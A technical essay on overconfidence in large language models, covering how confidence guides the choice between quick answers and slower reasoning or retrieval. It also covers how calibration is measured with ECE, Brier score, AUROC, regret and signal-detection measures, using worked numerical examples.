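# Overconfidence in large language models and the choice between fast and slow strategies

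## Confidence and the choice between fast and slow strategies

A large language model can answer a question in several ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it can immediately answer "Canberra" (or "Sydney") from associations it learned in training. It can write out some reasoning first: Sydney is the largest city, Melbourne was its rival, and the new federation built a capital between them. Or it can search the web and copy the answer from a page. These methods differ in accuracy and in how much time and computation they take, and the choice among them comes before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

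Confidence is the natural guide for choosing between a fast and a slow strategy, but overconfidence can make it misleading. A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. If its confidence in a quick answer is too high, there seems to be little reason to use a slower strategy.

A fast strategy means answering at once from what the model has stored, with little or no written reasoning and no outside help. A slow strategy is any that takes more time or computation, such as deliberation (writing out step-by-step reasoning before answering), retrieval (fetching outside text), a second attempt, or a handover to a stronger solver. The survey *Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes quick answers from deliberate ones, and the model's own parameters from outside tools. The second distinction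 matters in practice because deliberation can't supply a fact that the model never stored. But deliberation and retrieval can be treated alike when deciding whether extra effort is worthwhile, since both use more time or computation to try to get a better answer.

Vendors already offer a choice between fast and slow strategies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes how GPT-5 routes each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model according to the request's complexity and the tools it needs. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting that runs from none to max. A model can also make the choice itself. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model whose first token determines whether it answers as quickly as possible, reasons briefly or reasons at length. Most of the extra cost of the longer modes comes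 from the reasoning text. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens took a median 94.7% of the spending in the runs it analysed with reasoning switched on.

### Kinds of confidence

To do better than a default choice between fast and slow strategies, a system needs an estimate of how likely each is to succeed. Researchers get these estimates from a model in several ways, which can give different results.

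Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that the model gives in words or numbers, as in "Canberra, 95% sure". It works even when the vendor doesn't give access to the model's internals, which is why *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses it. Token-probability confidence is based on the probability the model assigns to every possible next token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve directly as confidence. Free-form answers are harder to score because different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", split the probability of the same answer.

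Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question ten times with random sampling and count how often it gives each answer. If it answers "Canberra" seven times, its confidence in that answer is estimated at 0.7. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes the question) to predict whether the answer will be right.

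Agreement among repeated answers measures how consistent a model's output is, not whether it is correct. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital has perfect agreement and is wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that, on factual multiple-choice questions, models' stated confidence had essentially no correlation with accuracy before training. Fine-tuning improved the correlation substantially in all 10 models and on all 5 datasets. But the trained confidence followed accuracy only on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions it followed the consistency of the model's output, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy. The lack of correlation before training may be unusual, since Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of reasoning tasks in which confidence and accuracy did correlate, though imperfectly.

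In-advance confidence is an estimate of success made before an attempt, and after-the-fact confidence is one made once the answer exists. A gate is a rule outside the model's answer that sends low-confidence cases to a slow strategy. It can use either kind of confidence to judge the fast strategy, since it can ask for an estimate first or let the model answer and then assess the result. For the slow strategy it can use only in-advance confidence, because running that strategy to find out would already use the extra time and compute.

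### Monitoring and control

Psychologists studying memory faced a version of this problem. Koriat (2000) calls the assessment of one's own knowledge "monitoring" and the processes that presumably use its output "control". The distinction goes back to *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. It compares communication between the two levels to a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, because information flows up from the object level. Control is like speaking, because the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level does. Control yields no information by itself, so it needs monitoring, but the two are logically independent.

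A student may stop studying a half-learned chapter because they wrongly feel sure of it, which is a monitoring problem, or despite knowing that it is half-learned, which is a control problem. An observer may not be able to tell which has happened. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly, but they recalled 49% on the later test. The result alone doesn't show whether they misjudged their learning or judged it fairly and stopped anyway. The same ambiguity applies to a language model that answers too soon, and the evidence on models is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence guides whether a model declines to answer, whereas *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that lower confidence does not reliably lead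 to longer reasoning.

Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as imperfect measurements to be compared with performance. A model's stated confidence deserves the same treatment, because the model generates it like any other text.

A wider analogy is with dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2. The analogy is useful to the extent that people and models both have to decide, from a quick impression, whether a question is worth more effort. On general-knowledge questions, people can judge whether they will recall an answer in less time than it takes to recall it. When a first search of memory fails, Nelson and Narens suggest, people decide whether to continue by weighing the effort against the rewards. People's quick impressions also mislead them in a way that resembles overconfidence in models.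 In hurried reasoning, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the ease with which an answer comes creates an illusion that it is correct.

The analogy breaks down at the level of mechanism. In the human theory, System 2 often regulates or overrides System 1 within one mind. In a commercial AI product, the switch may be a menu setting or a separate router, so the answering model need not have judged anything. The slow answer also often comes from the same network that would have given the quick one, so both can contain the same mistake about Sydney. Retrieval has no obvious place in a two-system scheme, and Jia and colleagues add a third category for it. The term "metacognition" is also unsettled. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what it means for a language model, and much of the literature applies it to any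 model that reviews and revises its output. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translated Nelson and Narens's theory into algorithms for language models but offers no experiments. It is safer to use "fast" and "slow" to describe a strategy's procedure and the resources it uses, without implying anything about minds.

### The decision rule

Suppose that a correct answer is worth $V$, a wrong one does damage $L$, and the slow strategy costs $c$ more than the fast one. Let $p_{\text{fast}}$ and $p_{\text{slow}}$ be the true chances that each strategy gives a correct answer. The expected value of answering fast is

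$$p_{\text{fast}}V - (1 - p_{\text{fast}})L = p_{\text{fast}}(V+L) - L.$$

The slow strategy has the same form, less its extra cost:

$$p_{\text{slow}}(V+L) - L - c.$$

Subtract the first from the second and the lone $L$ cancels. The slow strategy pays when

$$(p_{\text{slow}} - p_{\text{fast}})(V+L) > c.$$

$V+L$ is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. The rule multiplies it by how much the slow route improves the chance of being right, then compares the product with the value of the extra resources that route uses. A low chance of success on the fast route is therefore not in itself a reason to take the slow one. If a user asks what a neighbour ate for breakfast, both routes have almost no chance of being right, so an hour of reasoning would not help.

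Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied cascades, in which a model that uses little compute handles an input first and can pass it to one that uses more. They proved that the best possible policy calls the second model exactly when its chance of being correct exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. This is the rule above with $V+L$ set to 1.

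Solving the inequality for the fast strategy turns it into a confidence threshold. Answer at once when

$$p_{\text{fast}} \geq p_{\text{slow}} - \frac{c}{V+L}.$$

Most practical gates compare the fast model's confidence with one fixed threshold, which amounts to assuming that $p_{\text{slow}}$ is much the same for every question. This is sometimes good enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the fast model's confidence suffices when it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models does. A slow model with a constant error rate meets that condition, but a specialist does not. If the slow model is excellent on chemistry and poor on everything else, a gate that uses only the fast model's confidence will send it history questions that the fast model would answer better.

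One remedy is to predict the improvement directly. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains its gate to find the cases in which the small model is wrong and the large one is right. This target omits the cases in which a slow strategy spoils a correct answer. If a slow strategy corrects the answers to 30% of questions and spoils the answers to 5%, the net improvement is 25 percentage points, and the rule for choosing a strategy should use only that net figure.

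The penalty for using the slow strategy can also be a multiplier. Ding and colleagues study a model that can answer a factual question directly or retrieve first, and they multiply the reward after retrieval by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Retrieval is then worthwhile when $\gamma p_{\text{slow}} \geq p_{\text{fast}}$. This form suits a delay that makes a right answer less valuable, but token charges are better subtracted because they apply whether the answer is right or wrong.

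The rule applies directly to published trade-offs. *Exstill* reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. With no penalty for errors, the higher setting is worthwhile on average only if the added tokens cost less than 9.2% of the value of a correct answer. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained scores 1.4 points lower than its base model (78.2% against 79.6%) but uses 1,985 fewer tokens per response. That trade-off is good for homework help but possibly bad for a structural calculation. Averages like these also hide the variation between questions that makes choosing a strategy worthwhile.

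### When overconfidence changes the choice

Suppose $V = 1$, $L = 0$ and $c = 0.10$, and the true chances of success are 0.55 for the fast strategy and 0.80 for the slow one. The fast strategy is worth 0.55 and the slow one is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the slow strategy is better by 0.15. If the model estimates the fast strategy's chance of success at 0.90 and the slow one's correctly at 0.80, the slow strategy appears worse by 0.20, and the model answers at once. The model has followed the rule correctly, so the 0.15 it loses on every such question is due entirely to the error in monitoring.

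The table shows variations of the example. Each pair gives the fast strategy's chance first and the slow strategy's second, and the last column gives the value lost through the choice.

| Case | True chances | Estimated chances | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.80 | Slow | 0 |
| Fast chance inflated | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | Fast | 0.15 |
| Fast chance inflated, but already high | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | Fast | 0 |
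| Both inflated equally | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.98 | Slow | 0 |
| Both pushed near 1 | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.98 | Fast | 0.15 |
| Slow chance inflated | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.95 | Slow | 0.05 |

When the fast strategy's true chance of success is 0.75, overconfidence does no harm, because the slow strategy would add only 0.05 to that chance and carries a penalty of 0.10. Overconfidence does harm only when it moves the estimate across the threshold, which is 0.70 here. A model with a true chance of 0.69 and an estimate of 0.71 wrongly chooses the fast strategy and loses 0.01. A model with a true chance of 0.55 and an estimate of 0.65 has a larger error but loses nothing, because it still chooses the slow strategy. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the general result that a wrong choice loses the true net advantage of the option not taken, regardless of the size of the confidence error that led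 to it.

Whether overconfidence is harmless also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer in the third case does damage of 3, then $V+L$ is 4, the slow strategy's 0.05 improvement is worth 0.20, and answering fast gives up a net 0.10. Answering quickly can therefore be a good strategy for trivia but a poor one for drug doses, even if the model is equally overconfident about both.

Equal inflation of the fast and slow estimates cancels when the rule uses only the difference between them, but it can change the choice under other rules. A gate that compares only the fast estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.70 answers at once when that estimate is inflated to 0.73, because the matching error in the slow estimate plays no part in the comparison. Under the discounted rule of Ding and colleagues, with $\gamma = 0.7$, the true figures narrowly favour retrieval (0.56 against 0.55), but the inflated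 ones favour a direct answer (0.73 against 0.686). Equal inflation also matters when the model may decline to answer, because the value of declining doesn't change with confidence. Suppose again that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, and let the true chances be 0.45 and 0.70. The slow strategy is then worth −0.30, so the model should decline, which is worth zero. If the model overestimates both chances by 0.15, the slow strategy appears to be worth +0.30, which is better than declining.

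Overconfidence can also shrink the apparent difference between the strategies, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the example, the slow strategy's true chance of success is 0.80, so its estimate can be at most 0.20 too high, and a model that is sure of nearly everything puts both estimates close to 1. In the fifth case, the model still ranks the slow strategy first, but a true improvement of 0.25 appears to be only 0.03, well below what would justify using the slow strategy. To choose correctly, the model has to know how much more accurate the slow strategy is, not just that it is more accurate.

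In the last case, the model judges its quick answer accurately but overestimates the benefit of thinking longer, so it accepts a 0.10 penalty for the extra effort to gain an improvement worth 0.05. Overconfidence can therefore lead to too much effort or too little, depending on which estimate is more inflated.

### The value of computation

The rule is a small instance of an older idea. Statistical decision theory prices an observation by how much it improves the decision that follows, and, as *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) recounts, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same principle in 1991 to an agent's own computations. The field that grew from this is rational metareasoning, roughly the theory of when to stop thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation $k$, for an agent with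 beliefs $b$, in a form equivalent to

$$\text{VOC}(k, b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(k).$$

Here $b'$ stands for the beliefs the agent might hold after the computation, and $U$ is the usefulness of an action. The first term inside the brackets is the value of the best action after the computation, and the second is the value of the best action available now. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value. If the only available computation is the slow strategy, and the best current action is to give the fast answer, the formula reduces to $(p_{\text{slow}} - p_{\text{fast}})(V+L) - c$.

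Both terms depend on the agent's beliefs, so overconfidence can affect the choice. A strategy's chance of being right is at most 1, so the apparent improvement can't exceed $(1 - \hat{p}_{\text{fast}})(V+L)$, where $\hat{p}_{\text{fast}}$ is the agent's estimate of the chance that the fast strategy is right. With the numbers above and an estimate of 0.90, this limit is 0.10, which equals the cost, so even a slow strategy that was always right would only break even. A sufficiently overconfident model will therefore skip search or reasoning even if it doesn't underrate them, because its estimate for its first answer leaves too little room for improvement.

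The theory assumes an agent that can ignore a bad result. If new information is worthless, the agent keeps its old answer and loses only the effort spent thinking, so thinking never lowers the expected quality of the answer. Language models do not fit this assumption well. Jia and colleagues note that long reasoning can contain spurious steps that mislead the final answer, and that retrieved text can spread its own errors. A model's $p_{\text{slow}}$ can therefore fall below its $p_{\text{fast}}$, and an estimate of 0.90 for the fast route and 0.80 for the slow one is not obviously wrong.

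The one-shot rule also misses computations that are useful only because of later ones. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the fuller definition, in which the value of a step includes the best continuation after it, minus a penalty for the whole sequence. Suppose that each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and that a search returns only the title of a relevant document. The search alone looks like a loss because the answer has not changed. Reading the document then raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.55 to 0.80. Together the two steps gain 0.15 after penalties, but a model that evaluates each step separately never runs the search.

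De Sabbata and colleagues turned the idea into a training signal. They rewarded a piece of reasoning for how much it raised the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token, and then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that scored above average for its question. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, this method produced an average output of 170.8 tokens, compared with 222.7 for STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever it reaches a correct answer. Accuracy was no lower. The reward can measure the benefit of reasoning this precisely because the correct answer is known during training. When a user asks about Australia, the model has to estimate how much reasoning would help without knowing the answer.

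## How the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the answers it gives at a confidence of 0.9. Since one in ten of those answers should be wrong, a single error doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. Researchers have to ask many questions with known answers and compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this requires only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct, and that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

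### From question to score

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, followed a typical procedure with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to answer a question and then rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). They required a strict reply format and excluded replies that broke it. (In pilot runs without the whole-number rule, about 8% of replies gave a fraction or a range such as "85–90".) They then rescaled the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and compared each answer with the correct one.

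This prompt measures confidence after the fact. For mathematics problems, Dai and Wang also asked for a step-by-step solution first, so the model was rating an answer it had reached by deliberation. Those ratings are weak evidence of how well the model would judge a quick answer to the same problem, which is the judgement a gate needs.

Errors in marking answers can also distort the measured gap. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open models on factual questions. An earlier version of the paper used a marking program that often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence. Human checkers found that the program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Every correct answer marked wrong lowers the measured accuracy, so a wordy model can look more overconfident than it is. The earlier version also reported that the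 less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. After Cacioli fixed the program, this relationship weakened on one dataset and vanished on the other.

### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, and 42 of those are correct. It gives the other 40 with a confidence of 0.70, and 18 are correct.

The simplest score is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

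$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's mean confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.25. A positive gap means overconfidence. Because the gap is an average, opposite errors cancel. For example, a model might state 0.90 confidence on half of its answers and 0.50 on the other half, and be right 70% of the time in both halves. Its signed gap is 0, although its stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.20 in each half.

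Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances according to the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the 100-answer example, the bin at 0.95 confidence has an accuracy of 0.70, and the bin at 0.70 confidence has an accuracy of 0.45. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.25 in both bins, so ECE is 0.25. It equals the signed gap because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. For the half-and-half model, ECE is 0.20.

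A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If the model in the example had stated 0.60 on all 100 answers, its ECE would be 0, but its right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. Cacioli makes the same point with two imaginary models. One reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model has the worse ECE (0.16 against 0), but its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

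The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The score over the 100 answers is 0.2875, and lower is better. If the researcher relabels the two groups with their actual accuracies, 0.70 and 0.45, the score falls by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 calibration error. The remaining 0.225 is due to uncertainty about individual answers, since even a correct label of 0.70 doesn't show which 18 of the 60 answers are wrong. Stating 0.60 for every answer gives 0.24, slightly worse than the corrected labels, because it discards the difference between the groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score, unlike ECE, reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

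The last score measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives the form that counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat{p}^{+} > \hat{p}^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\hat{p}^{+} = \hat{p}^{-})$$

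The plus sign marks a correct answer and the minus sign a wrong one. The example has 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 22 = 924 pairs, and another 1,152 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (924 + 576) / 2,400 = 0.625. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

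Relabelling the groups as 0.70 and 0.45 leaves AUROC at 0.625 because their order stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that AUROC is unchanged by any rescaling that preserves the order, including temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still be severely overconfident. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows GPT-3.5 reaching an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions while its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

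### Reading the curves

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The example has two points, at (0.95, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.45), each 0.25 below the diagonal. With more bins, the diagram can show whether a model is overconfident everywhere or only near the top of the scale. This distinction matters because the choice of strategy depends on the errors near the confidence threshold.

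Another curve plots accuracy against the share of questions answered. The researcher ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the highest-ranked share and computes their accuracy. In the example, if ties are broken at random, accuracy is 0.70 for any share up to 60%, then falls to 0.60 as the share rises to 100%. The original and corrected labels produce the same curve because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

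The height of this curve depends on task skill as well as discrimination. When Cacioli kept the most confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gemma finished higher because it started higher, but Llama gained more from the selection. The curve describes the outcome well for a system that can decline to answer. If a system instead sends the removed questions to a slow strategy, the curve doesn't include the results for those questions.

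### Scoring the decision

Suppose a correct answer has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that a slow strategy is 75% accurate in both groups but reduces the payoff by 0.10. Under the decision rule, the model should answer at once when its chance of being right is at least 0.65. The original labels, 0.95 and 0.70, are both above this threshold, so the model uses the fast strategy for every question and its average payoff is 0.60. With the corrected labels, it uses the slow strategy for the 40 questions at 0.45, and the average payoff rises to 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.68.

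Regret is the payoff lost by not making the best possible choices. If $u_i(s)$ is the true expected payoff of strategy $s$ on question $i$, after costs, and $s_i$ is the strategy chosen, then

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max_{s} u_i(s) - u_i(s_i)\Bigr].$$

The original labels lose 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 on each of the 40 questions in the weaker group, so regret averages 0.08 per question over all 100 questions. The table also shows two other sets of labels for the same answers.

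| Labels for the two groups | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 (original) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2875 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.258 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.45 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.60 for both | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

With labels of 0.90 and 0.60, the model is still clearly overconfident, but this doesn't make its choices worse because 0.60 is below the threshold. Labelling everything 0.60 gives an ECE of 0 and a better Brier score but leads to worse choices, because all the questions go to the slow strategy, including 60 for which it raises accuracy by only 0.05 and carries a penalty of 0.10. AUROC doesn't show which labels lead to the best choices either, since it is the same for the labels with the highest regret and for two sets with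 no regret.

Regret also depends on what counts as the best possible choice. The table assumes a chooser who knows the accuracy of each group. A chooser who knew exactly which quick answers were wrong would send only those 40 questions to the slow strategy. If the slow strategy still succeeded on 75% of them, the payoff would be 0.86. Compared with that payoff, the original labels have a regret of 0.26 and the corrected labels 0.18. Relabelling the two groups can't remove the 0.18, because it comes from limited discrimination.

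To compute regret, a researcher has to run both strategies on the same questions, because confidence in the quick answer doesn't show how much the slow strategy would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. A model might output a confidence of 0.45 in both cases, even though retrieval can supply missing knowledge but can't clarify an ambiguous question.

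*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates regret from the model's own confidence instead of its accuracy. Models could answer a question or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and declining earned 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile when confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The paper's normalised regret is the distance between stated confidence and this threshold when the model answers below it or declines above it, and 0 otherwise.

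This version measures control and leaves out errors of monitoring. Applied to the 100 answers, it would give the original labels a regret of 0, because both exceed 0.65 and the model acts accordingly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest normalised regret, at 0.025, and GPT-5-nano the highest, at 0.368. But Qwen3-Next-Think had a much worse ECE than GPT-5-nano (0.816 against 0.479) and a worse average score after adjusting for the size of the penalty (−0.790 against −0.688). A model that nearly always states high confidence has few chances to act against stated doubt, so its regret on this definition can be low however many points it loses.

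### Prompts, scales and bins

In Dai and Wang's tests, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42.1% of questions. If a gate used GPT-5.2's ratings to choose between fast and slow strategies, raising the threshold from 94 to 96 would switch the strategy for 42% of questions, and no threshold could separate the better answers in that group from the worse ones.

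The limits of the scale also change the result. When Dai and Wang replaced the 0–100 scale with one from 60 to 100, models clustered their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. A rating of 95 rescales to 0.95 on the first scale but 0.875 on the second, so a model that habitually outputs 95 appears less confident on the second even though its assessment hasn't changed. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. Wording had less effect in GPT-5.2, the only model they checked for this. Telling it to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale made its confidence slightly less informative.

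ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. With a single bin, ECE equals the absolute value of the signed gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence again cancel. With many bins, each bin holds few answers, and chance differences can look like miscalibration. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.75, the closest its accuracy can come is 0.7 or 0.8, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05 there.

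The choice of bins can account for most of an apparent improvement. Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale, partly because it lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They calculated those figures with ten bins of equal width. When they instead put an equal number of answers in each bin, the same replies gave an ECE of 0.051 on the old scale and 0.048 on the new one. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the choice of scale changes the score than that a 0–20 scale improves the model's calibration.

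### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

A model that is usually right has little room to be overconfident. If two models state 0.98 confidence in every answer, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, their signed gaps are 0.03 and 0.38, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The same model can also have very different calibration errors on easier and harder tests. Llama-4-Maverick had an average ECE of 0.11 on Dai and Wang's three tests, where its accuracy was 76%, and 0.786 on Humanity's Last Exam in the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. The prompts also differed, so not all of the increase comes from difficulty.

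AUROC does not solve this problem. *The future of metacognition research* notes that it is unaffected by a general tendency to give high or low ratings, but still changes with task performance. One reason is that when a test mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones, a model can rank its answers well just by recognising the two types. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures using data from people making two-way choices. Many of them, including AUROC, depended strongly on task performance, and none had every property a good measure should have.

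Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, tried to separate these two abilities in language models. Their framework, DMC, uses signal detection theory, a psychological model of how well an observer tells two kinds of event apart. They turn each multiple-choice question into several two-option questions by pairing the correct option with each wrong one, in both orders. The language model chooses A or B and gives its confidence, which the researchers sort into a few levels.

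The theory assumes that each question produces an internal signal, which tends to be higher when B is correct, and that the model answers B when the signal exceeds a cut-off. Task skill is the distance between the average signals for the two kinds of question, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{d} = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\Pr(\text{answer B} \mid \text{B correct})\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\Pr(\text{answer B} \mid \text{A correct})\bigr)$$

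The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model answers B on 84% of the questions where B is correct and on 16% of those where A is correct, its $\hat{d}$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

DMC then calculates $d^{*}$, the task skill that would produce the observed pattern of confidence if self-judgement were ideal. To find it, the researchers add a cut-off for each confidence level and fit the statistical model to the data, requiring accuracy to rise with each level. The final score is $d^{*}/\hat{d}$. If $d^{*}$ is 1 in the example, the score is 0.5. The language model is 84% accurate, but its confidence is only as informative as that of a model with ideal self-judgement and about 69% accuracy.

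GPT-3.5's DMC score hardly changed across eight datasets, from mathematics to business ethics. With a plain request for confidence, the score's standard deviation was 0.9% of its mean, compared with 73% for AUROC, 63% for ECE and 40% for the Brier score. This fits the claim that DMC removes the effect of task difficulty, but it is weak evidence, because a measure that returned the same number for every dataset would vary even less. Models' ability to judge their own answers may also really differ by subject. Cacioli found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models studied.

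The method of obtaining confidence made a much larger difference. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.32 on DMC when it only stated its confidence, 0.53 when it also proposed several candidate answers, and 0.60 when the researchers estimated its confidence from the consistency of its repeated answers. A DMC score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence.

DMC closely resembles the M-ratio, an older psychological measure that also divides the skill implied by confidence by the skill shown in the answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the M-ratio's independence from task skill, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* found some dependence, though perhaps little enough to tolerate. Cacioli makes a more basic objection to using the M-ratio on open-ended questions. Because these questions offer no choice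 between A and B, researchers have to compute both parts of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the result close to 1. Dai and Wang define their M-ratio this way, which weakens their other main argument for the 0–20 scale. DMC avoids this problem by using two-option questions, but Liu and colleagues observe that such methods are harder to extend to the open-ended answers users usually want.

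Cacioli instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, as a share of the uncertainty there was to begin with:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the reduction in entropy. The result is 0 when confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct and 1 when it fully determines this. The measure works for any type of question. In the 100-answer example it is about 0.05. The four models in the study scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC did.

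## How overconfident language models are

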